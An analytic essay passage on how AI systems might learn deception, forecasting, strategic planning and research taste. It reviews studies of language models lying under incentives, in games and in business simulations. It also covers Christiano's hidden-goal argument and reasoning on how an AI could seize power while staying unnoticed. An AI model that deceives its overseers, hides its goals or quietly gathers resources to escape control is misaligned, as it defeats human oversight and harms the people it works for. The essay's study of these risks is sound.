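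In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to compete for an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each topic, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, although some of the increases were small. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in one model's social media posts but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the other's. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to those it wrote before training in 520 of 925 choices, so the practice on simulated customers carried over to some extent.

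The false claims do not seem to be why the models won customers. One model's sales pitches misrepresented products 57% more often after one kind of training, but its share of simulated customers hardly changed. Models optimised for persuasion showed a similar pattern. El and Zou did not check whether the models knew their claims were false, so some may have been mistakes.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for deception with KnownLieBench. A model plays a customer service agent and first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. The test counts only cases where it answers correctly. The model then talks to a simulated customer, with private instructions that give the company a reason to refuse the refund but don't mention lying. In a second version, the instructions tell the model to lie.

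| Model | Lies with only an incentive | Lies when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The ranges cover customers with different levels of trust. The rates measure willingness to lie, and a model that refuses may still be able to lie well. How often the lies worked is a better measure of skill. When the models had only an incentive, about 18% of lies succeeded against distrustful customers and 58% against trusting ones, among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare. The distrustful customers were more likely to look up the company's policy. As in the human research, checking a record exposed many lies, though real customers may behave differently.

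The same paper tested further training on small models. Training for honesty reduced lying, while training towards the company's interests did not clearly increase it. Training on examples graded for deception did not make lies more frequent either, but it made them more successful in ordinary conversations, where the model had no incentive to lie. A developer who only counted lies would miss this improvement in skill.

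Feedback can also discourage deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) scores a conversation by how false the listener's beliefs become. This measure matched human ratings of deception better than the others it tried. The paper then uses RL to make models less deceptive. But training that penalises deception only when someone detects it may instead reward concealment, which Holden Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*.

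### Social-deduction games

Social-deduction games give unusually good feedback on lying. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill a villager each night, and each day all the players discuss who the werewolves are and vote someone out. Avalon and Among Us also have a few hidden traitors in a larger group. The rules determine who is lying and who wins, so a program can play thousands of games and learn the truth after each one.

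Programs do improve with this kind of practice. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small models to play the loyal crew in a game based on Among Us. Besides rewarding wins, the training taught them to identify the traitor and discuss their suspicions. These models won twice as often as models trained by reinforcement learning on the game alone. They sometimes lied too, although their goal was to find the traitor.

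In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models received rewards for correctly inferring other players' roles and influencing those players, rather than for winning. Their win rate at Avalon still rose from almost zero to between 65% and 75%. Feedback on intermediate steps can therefore help with a social game, but a win rate doesn't separate skill at lying from skill at spotting lies or at playing the game.

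A liar can also win because its opponents are weak. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that when language models play Werewolf, the werewolves win far more often than the villagers. The werewolves have a natural advantage because they know who everyone is, but the paper attributes the size of the gap mainly to the models' poor judgement of incomplete and deceptive information.

More deception doesn't necessarily help a model win. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language models. The traitors mostly gave vague or evasive answers rather than outright lies. They did this more under pressure, but it rarely helped them win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found something similar when models competed for contracts. Instructions that allowed deception made the models' bids more deceptive, but one group won 66% of contests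 under those instructions, compared with 80% when the instructions did not mention deception. Models that lie too much may become less believable.

These models may not have practised deceiving people, since most of their opponents were other language models. A lie in these games also needs to last only until the game ends, even in Diplomacy, where Cicero negotiated with human players.

### Why sustained deception is hard to practise

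Trial and error works much less well for a deception that has to last for months. Suppose one way of handling questions carries a 1% risk of exposure at each meeting and another carries 0.1%. By the formula used for the canvasser, a deceiver would need roughly 1,050 meetings with each method to detect the difference. The riskier method would lead to about ten exposures in that many meetings, and for a human deceiver the first might well end the deception.

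Bond and DePaulo suggest that skilled liars may have trouble keeping relationships, because people who discover a serious lie avoid the liar and warn others. Being caught could have worse consequences for an AI system. If a company caught one copy of a model in an elaborate deception, it would have reason to suspect every other copy and could retrain or withdraw them all.

Feedback on a deception can be misleading until the deception is exposed. The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials caught many of his rivals using banned drugs. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used them throughout his career. Each season without exposure must have made his concealment look secure, but he could not tell from those seasons whether it would survive a later investigation.

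The experiments on language models gave the models little practice of this kind. The conversations in which Williams and colleagues trained models to manipulate users lasted only one or two exchanges. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They blamed their training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

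A simulator could give a system more attempts at deception, with little consequence for failure, but it would have to include investigators who interview several people, find old documents and return months later with new questions. If the simulated investigators never checked bank records, the system would learn that those records could not expose it.

### Deception without practice

Christiano's argument about hidden long-term goals would make practice less important. He described it in the same exchange with Barak and Edelman as his argument about longer feedback, but it doesn't depend on that argument. It runs as follows:

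1. During training on short tasks, a system happens to acquire some long-term goal.
2. The system understands that training will change it if it scores badly.
3. It can usually serve its goal best if it still has that goal once people start using it.
4. It therefore scores as well as it can in training, whatever the goal is.

A very wide range of long-term goals would lead to good scores in this way, but only a narrow range of short-term goals would, chiefly the goal of scoring well. Christiano thought training could produce either kind of goal, and called the outcome a messy empirical question. He did not necessarily expect the problem early in training, but thought a sufficiently capable system would eventually understand the argument. It would be hard to tell from a system's behaviour which kind of goal it had, because an honest system and one with a hidden goal would both behave well.

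If he is right, the system doesn't have to learn from failed lies. During training, it deceives people about its goal mainly by doing its work properly, which requires much less skill than maintaining a false story. It needs more skill later, when it starts to act on its goal and has to hide what it is doing, but good behaviour in training would give it little practice at this.

One respondent found the story plausible but speculative. The respondent argued that how training shapes a system's goals probably depends on the system's overall structure, so without close analogies to existing systems, most predictions about those goals are likely to be wrong. In the same discussion, Barak questioned where the long-term goal would come from.

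Barak and Edelman had also argued that training on short tasks should consistently produce a long-term goal only if the goal helps with those tasks. They pointed out that a language model could make its later words easy to predict by repeating "blah", losing a little at first and gaining much more afterwards. Language models don't do this, because training scores each prediction separately on text that people wrote.

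The example shows that a model need not sacrifice reward now for more reward later. The example is less effective against Christiano's argument, in which the system sacrifices nothing and scores well on every task. But Christiano's argument still depends on the system acquiring such a goal, and shows only that training might fail to remove it.

Even a system with a hidden goal might not be able to reason its way to a successful deception. It could read about thousands of frauds and spy cases, but those are mostly the ones that someone discovered, so it could learn more from them about how deceivers get caught than about how they avoid it.

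Reasoning can replace practice when the relevant facts are available, as in the company-buying problem where the best offer was $0. Someone deceiving an investigator usually lacks some of these facts, such as which records the investigator has seen or who else has talked. A system that could read an organisation's emails and files might know far more of them than a human fraudster, so its ability to deceive without practice depends partly on what people let it see.

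## Forecasting and strategic planning

Forecasting means estimating how likely an event is. Strategic planning means choosing actions that make a desired event more likely, often over months or years and against opponents. Suppose a factory has a 10% chance of running out of steel by June. That forecast is little help to a manager deciding whether to sign a second supplier, who needs one forecast with the supplier and another without.

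Plans are also harder to score than forecasts. By June everyone knows whether the steel ran out, so the 10% forecast gets a Brier score. But if the manager signed the second supplier and the steel lasted, nobody knows whether it would have lasted without that contract. Scoring is harder still because people can react to a plan, while a hurricane doesn't react to a forecast. The first supplier, for example, may stop giving the factory priority when it hears about the second.

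Someone can forecast accurately and still plan badly. Suppose 40% of companies that hire a turnaround consultant go bankrupt within two years, compared with 5% of other companies. A forecaster who learns that a company has hired one should raise the estimated chance of bankruptcy. But a manager who avoids consultants for that reason is making a mistake, because companies hire consultants when they are already in trouble. Recht (2026) argues more generally in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* that predicting well does not imply understanding the world, and says that mathematics can prove it.

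### Political experts over the long term

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored more than 80,000 of their probabilities. A typical question was whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The average expert did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

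Kahneman and Klein thought the experts failed because long-term political forecasting is impossible, not because they lacked ability or effort. Tetlock's data only partly fit this view, since some experts were consistently better than others. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds beat those who explained everything with one big theory. But some of their advantage came from avoiding extreme probabilities, which takes caution more than knowledge of politics.

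Feedback was also poor. Pundits rarely state a probability, so a vague prediction can be consistent with almost any outcome. The study could not show how well people would forecast if someone scored them regularly.

### The Good Judgment tournaments

A later tournament tested this. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, began a four-year contest in which research teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. Because the project assigned volunteers to different conditions at random, it could measure what helped:

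- About an hour of training, for example in starting from how often similar events have happened, improved accuracy by roughly 10%.
- People who worked in teams were about 23% more accurate than people who worked alone.
- The project put the most accurate 2% of volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, into teams together. About 70% of them were still in the top group a year later, so most had not simply been lucky.

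The project also combined forecasts using a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, then moved the average further from 50%. If several people have different evidence and each arrives at 70%, their combined evidence may justify 80%.

Most of the questions covered a few months, and almost all less than a year. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead. Tetlock has acknowledged that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. The two studies do not really conflict, because events a few months away have valid cues that people can learn with good scoring, whereas Tetlock's earlier experts often had to forecast several years ahead.

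Slow-moving subjects may be an exception. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

### AI against professional forecasters

AI systems have caught up with good human forecasters quickly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters,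 while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two.

Metaculus runs the most careful comparison of bots and professional forecasters. A team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, with the professionals' forecasts hidden so that the bots cannot copy them. Each team's forecast is roughly the average of its members' forecasts. The score compares the probabilities that the two teams assigned to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, if the professionals gave the right answer a 60% probability, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 49%.

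| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear human lead |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest figures, with a gap of 0.26 points between the professionals and the bots. That gap is negligible, but there were too few questions to show that the teams are equally good. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies that the true difference could be about six points in either direction. The same caution applies to the spring result, which Metaculus warned readers not to call a tie. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions that season, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

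In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, probably because most of the extra bots were weaker.

AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In spring 2026 the best AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest by 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete, now works with one of the companies involved. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September an AI won for the first time, and *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI also took second place.

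The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison because it adds up points across questions. This rewards entrants who answer everything and update often, which bots can do easily. Winning also requires a specialised system. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot using an ordinary Claude model came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring, and 33rd of the 54 who answered most of the questions. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

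### Old baselines and copied prices

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

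Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are important parts of their method. The objection is reasonable, given how much teams helped in the original tournaments. The company also noted that professionals had beaten the bots at Metaculus by large margins, but by spring that lead had shrunk to 1.25 points.

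The second objection was that AI systems may copy the market. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In a Financial Times test, an AI predicted American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably did better.

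Copying prediction markets is a sensible way to win a forecasting contest, but it's of little use to a planner whose question has no market, such as whether a particular employee will resign if a rival company offers her a job.

### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can train a language model to forecast without waiting for new events to happen. The model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, so developers can ask it to predict later events whose outcomes they already know. This largely removes the delay in feedback.

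Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic did this in early 2026:

1. Mantic used language models to write about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen before this date?", covering August 2024 to December 2025.
2. For each question, a research system collected relevant background.
3. The model being trained read the background and produced eight forecasts, each with its own reasoning.
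4. The training program rewarded each forecast by its Brier score and made the reasoning behind the better ones more likely.

Suppose one attempt gives an event a probability of 80% and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16 (lower is better), so training favours the first. But the second may have been closer to the true probability, in which case training has rewarded luck. This makes the feedback noisy but not biased, because stating the correct probability still gives the best Brier score on average. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* compares this with pretraining, where a model is sometimes penalised for a good prediction because the next word was a typo.

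Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports Mantic's tests of the model on unseen questions, scored on a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models tested. The probability it typically gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to about 69%. Further training did not help. Without the research system and Mantic's other tools, the gain was only 3 points. The post also reports that in November a newer Mantic system was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost.

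The 10,000 questions contain less information than 10,000 independent questions would, because many depend on the same events. A surprising change in American tariffs could settle hundreds of them at once. This problem is worse for long-range training. To practise ten-year forecasts, a model would need a cutoff at least ten years ago, and all the questions a developer could write about 2016 to 2026 would draw on the same decade of events.

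### How leaked answers spoil tests

Training and testing on past events work only if the answers stay hidden. A search tool may return an article updated after the event. The question itself can also give the answer away, because a program that writes questions from news reports is much more likely to ask whether an obscure politician will become prime minister if that politician did. To prevent leaks, *Curating the Future* lets the system search only a stored collection of news. It also found that training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.

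Even a few leaked answers can distort a comparison between AI systems and human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, while superforecasters had 0.081. If a system as accurate as GPT-4.5 found the answers to a fifth of the questions, its score would fall to 0.081, the same as the superforecasters' score, without any improvement in judgement.

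In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

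Live tournaments avoid the problem because the answers do not exist yet when the forecasts are due. The Metaculus results therefore deserve more weight than tests on past events, even though they cover far fewer questions.

### The prediction about geopolitics

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting still holds as worded. In summer 2026, the ten professionals were very slightly ahead of the bots. Their combined forecast was an average of individual ones, and a team that discussed the questions, which the prediction allows, might have done better. The Cup compared individual entrants, and its questions covered business, science and sport as well as geopolitics.

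The trend supports them less. If trained people are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should level off near the human score. The two 2026 results, −1.25 and −0.26, do little to show whether AI is levelling off or about to move ahead. Several more seasons near zero would support the prediction, while a clear AI lead over several seasons against teams that discuss their forecasts would refute it.

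Equal accuracy may matter a good deal in practice, because AI can make far more forecasts than people can in the same time. Mantic's newer system made 100,000 forecasts of revenue and profit for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. It forecast each company's results with and without each of 50 scenarios. No team of superforecasters could do that in a reasonable time.

These are conditional forecasts, which are closer to what planners need. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers have yet to test properly. These forecasts are hard to score because each scenario either happens or does not, so half of Mantic's 100,000 forecasts can never be checked against a result. The other half may still reflect what tends to accompany a scenario rather than what it causes, as with the turnaround consultants.

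### Measuring whether a plan worked

Where many people face similar decisions, a randomised trial can show what a plan achieved. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The advice was fairly basic, such as keeping track of stock and recording defects, yet productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The owners had years of experience and a strong interest in profit, but had not made these changes. Management therefore had plenty of room to improve, although human consultants already knew how to improve it.

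In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a random group of them access to a business mentor based on GPT-4. On average, the mentor had no clear effect. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the study's design is good because it shows what would have happened without the advice. With thousands of such businesses to learn from, a developer could train an AI adviser on the measured effects of its advice.

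Narayanan and Kapoor think the consequences of mistakes will keep this kind of learning slow. They contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours, with self-driving cars, whose developers needed more than two decades because they could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed. They also point out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each one. Their argument is strong for drug policy or national economies, but weaker for prices, advertisements and other small decisions, on which companies already run experiments every day.

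### Chief executives' test scores

Barak and Edelman are sceptical about AI strategists partly because of evidence about human leaders. In cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army, those who later became doctors or engineers tended to score higher than those who became chief executives or politicians. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, chief executives should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, which they do not.

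One respondent objected that companies also select for other qualities, such as charisma and emotional intelligence, and that this alone would lower the average score. In a simple model, success depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of which is cognitive ability, and the top 0.1% of people overall become chief executives. Their cognitive ability would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 14% of the population, even though it matters as much as every other trait.

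In the same model, someone who was average in nine traits and ten standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability would also make the top 0.1%. No such person exists, so the Swedish data cannot show whether the benefits continue that far. Barak and Edelman expect the benefits to diminish, while the model assumes they do not. The scores are compatible with both views, so they are weak evidence for either.

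### AI systems running businesses

Business simulations test planning more directly. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine. A model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over several months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model failed badly in some runs. Some forgot orders or assumed that a delivery had arrived before it did, and never recovered. Each decision was easy on its own, so the main problem was sticking to a simple plan.

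Newer models were steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a harder version that lasts a simulated year with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so better planning could still add a lot.

Some of the profit came from dishonesty. Opus 4.6, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, promised a customer a refund it never paid, lied to suppliers and agreed on prices with competitors. A real business that did this might face lawsuits or lose customers, and a model trained on such a simulator would learn that these risks don't exist.

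Real customers have been harder to handle than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. A later version with newer models and better tools mostly made a profit. But when The Wall Street Journal put a similar system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give its stock away, and it lost more than $1,000.

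The newsroom is a small example of opponents who adapt. The reporters tried one story after another until something worked, then told their colleagues. A strategy that had succeeded with ordinary customers failed once people looked for its weaknesses. Newer models may well be harder to fool, and a shop's managers can also limit what any system is allowed to give away.

### Plans with only one attempt

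Plans to seize power from people who resist are the hardest kind to learn. Businesses can change their prices every week, but a failed attempt to take over a government usually ends the career of whoever made it and leads others to tighten security, so a second attempt would face different conditions.

A learner can get some second-hand experience from history. Powell and Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counted 457 attempts, of which about half succeeded. If half the attempts had used each of two methods, then by the formula used for the canvasser, a learner could detect only differences in success rate of about 13 percentage points or more. Even a difference that large might mislead, because plotters choose when to act, and a method may look good only because they used it against weak governments. Almost all the plotters also had soldiers on their side, which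 an AI system would not.

The risk of failure accumulates over the steps of a plan, as it does over repeated meetings in a long deception. A ten-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each step works only about 35% of the time. To raise the overall success rate to 90%, a planner would have to eliminate about nine-tenths of the failures at every step without having carried out the whole plan before.

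A system could practise some of the steps separately. Writing software and persuading people both give quick feedback, and success at them may carry over. It is much harder to practise predicting how people will react when several steps happen at once and they realise what is going on. A simulation could include such reactions, but nobody would know whether the reactions were realistic, because the real event has never happened.

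### Plans that need little prediction

One respondent to Barak and Edelman argued that a very capable system would avoid planning in which it had no advantage and instead make simple, short-term plans that relied on its strengths, such as breaking into computers and copying itself. More generally, a planner that cannot tell what it will need can gather money, computing power and allies, and keep its options open. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that, in certain idealised environments, most goals are best served by actions that leave more options available.

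Being able to exploit many opportunities can be more useful than predicting which one will arise. Suppose each of ten independent opportunities has a 10% chance of arising. A planner who prepares for one of them succeeds 10% of the time, and a much better forecaster who can find one with a 20% chance succeeds 20% of the time. A planner with enough resources to exploit any of the ten succeeds 65% of the time.

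This calculation leaves out opponents, and Turner and colleagues' main results also concern a single decision-maker that nobody is trying to stop. If preparing for each opportunity carries a 10% risk that someone notices and ends the whole plan, preparing for all ten succeeds only about 23% of the time. Preparing for six or seven, the best number, raises that only to about 25%. If the risk is 1% for each, the planner can prepare for 23 similar opportunities and succeed about 72% of the time. The plan needs little foresight, but it depends heavily on staying unnoticed, and sustained deception is also hard to practise.

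A planner can also replace some foresight with quick reactions. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast because it responds to each change in temperature. An AI system that checks its position every minute might need to look only a short way ahead, and it could respond faster than any committee. This works as long as mistakes are small and reversible, but it works less well for an open challenge to a government, which the system could not take back after seeing the response.

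People can use the same methods. Companies hold spare cash, armies keep reserves, and both can use AI to watch for threats. The reply weakens the claim that long-term unpredictability would protect people, but it doesn't show that an AI system would win. That would depend on whether the system could gather resources faster than its opponents, or without alarming them.

People might give the system those resources willingly. A company that is pleased with an AI system's work may let it run purchasing, then the budget, and then hiring. After each step, the company gets prompt feedback on profits, but none on how the system would behave once the company could no longer take back control.

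## Research taste

Research taste, the ability to judge in advance what is worth studying, can be as hard to learn as strategic planning. When a scientist chooses a research programme, the results may take years, and nobody sees what the rejected options would have produced. But research also involves many smaller decisions, some of which get quick, accurate feedback.

Suppose a researcher wants language models to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. She first decides whether the question is worth a year of her time, then chooses an experiment, such as splitting long numbers into single digits before the model reads them. If the error rate falls from 10% to 9%, she has to judge whether the improvement is real or due to chance. If it is real, she has to work out which part of the result matters. For example, only the sums with very long numbers may have improved, which would suggest that the model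 has trouble reading numbers rather than adding them. She makes these last two judgements after the experiment and uses them to decide which work is worth doing next.

| Judgement | Usual feedback | Usual delay | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whether later work builds on the answer | Years or decades | Late, and missing for questions nobody pursued |
| Choosing the next experiment | The result of that experiment | Hours in computing, often years in medicine | Noisy, and missing for experiments nobody ran |
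| Judging whether a result is real | An independent repeat, if anyone attempts one | Days to years | Often missing |
| Seeing what matters in a result | Colleagues' reactions, then later discoveries | Days for reactions, years for discoveries | Misleading if colleagues are following a fashion |

A scientist may choose only ten or so big questions in a career but run hundreds of experiments. Scientists should therefore learn much more from experience about running experiments than about choosing questions.

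### Taste and the speed of AI development

Research taste is dangerous mainly because it could speed up AI research, where computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. If one in 50 of its researchers' ideas improves a model, 1,000 experiments produce 20 improvements. An AI system whose ideas worked one time in ten would get 100 from the same number of experiments. Those improvements could help build a better system, which might choose experiments even better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

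Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that automating AI research would make it harder for people to understand or control what happens next, and that companies would have strong incentives to remove people from the process. Some of those companies share the concern. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

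If AI systems can write code but have poor taste, people still have to make the decisions, which limits how much AI can speed up the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cites Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose programming takes 80% of a project's time and deciding what to do takes 20%. If AI makes the programming 100 times faster, the whole project goes only 4.8 times faster.

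How much this matters depends on how much of the work requires judgement. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research is software engineering. If so, a system with mediocre taste could still speed up the field considerably.

### Peer reviewers and grant panels

Experienced scientists often disagree about which research is good. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. They disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Because both committees rejected most papers, this meant that one committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, that share would have been about 77%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23% of them, and a different committee would have rejected roughly half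 of the accepted papers.

Two committees could disagree and both have good taste if they valued different things, so Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, checked how often other researchers cited the papers over the following years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers could recognise weak papers but not pick out the best ones. Someone choosing a research question has much less to go on than these reviewers, who could read the finished paper.

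Authors don't seem to judge their own work much better. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed people who submitted papers to the 2021 conference. The median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 25% of papers were accepted. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Grant panels are a closer test of taste because they judge proposals before the work is done. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer related patents, even after controlling for the applicants' earlier records. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with the best scores and found that the scores were poor predictors of which projects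 would be more productive.

The two results are compatible because a modest difference in averages is easy to detect across so many grants but helps little in choosing between two strong proposals. Panels therefore have some taste, though perhaps not enough for the decisions they most often face. Neither study can show what the rejected proposals would have achieved, just as Hogarth's personnel manager could not see how rejected applicants would have performed.

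Scientists are better at judging whether a published result is real. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 attempts to repeat findings from the social and behavioural sciences. Before the results came in, researchers had bet on which findings would hold up, and the betting prices correctly predicted 73% of the outcomes. This fits the idea of fractionated expertise, since the same profession does well at one part of research taste and poorly at another.

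### Quality and fashion in citations

Citations are an attractive training reward because millions of papers have them, but while they are a reasonable sign of a paper's influence, they are a worse sign that it is right. Surprising claims are more interesting and also more likely to be false. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that papers in leading psychology, economics and general science journals were cited more if their findings had failed to replicate. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

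Short-term citations also undervalue unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that papers combining earlier research in the most novel ways were more likely than other papers to end up among the most cited 1%, but did poorly in their first few years. A developer who used three years of citations as a reward would train a system to avoid some of the most valuable research. Waiting fifteen years would reduce this bias, but the system would then learn what mattered to the field fifteen years ago.

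Using such a system could also corrupt its feedback. If thousands of researchers followed its advice and moved into the same topics, they would cite one another, and its predictions would come true whether or not the topics were important. The typhoid physician similarly caused the outcomes he predicted.

### Small experiments and automatic scores

AI developers have tried to make research a kinder environment, partly by testing ideas on small models before training large ones. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power to forecast GPT-4's final error at predicting text, and the forecast was accurate. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text. When they compared two collections using models with 150 million parameters, the better collection was also better for models with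 a billion parameters about 80% of the time. The small models needed about 2% as much computing power as the larger ones.

Small tests can miss ideas whose benefits grow with size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also finds that the transformer's advantage increases with the amount of computing power. A laboratory that tested the transformer only on very small models would have underrated it.

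Another method is to give the system a task with an automatic score. The start-up Recursive built a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. Clark reports in *Import AI 462* that the system set new records on three tasks: training a small language model as well as possible with a small computing budget, training one to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and speeding up programs that run on AI chips. Recursive says its approach works best when a goal is "well-defined, measurable, and quick enough to evaluate many times".

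These are real contributions to AI research, but they require a limited kind of taste. The system chooses the next experiment after people have chosen the question and how to measure success. In a similar project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the successful changes included adjusting the settings of a standard training method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that some only changed the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run. A better score from a new seed is due to luck, so it doesn't help researchers learn how to train the next model.

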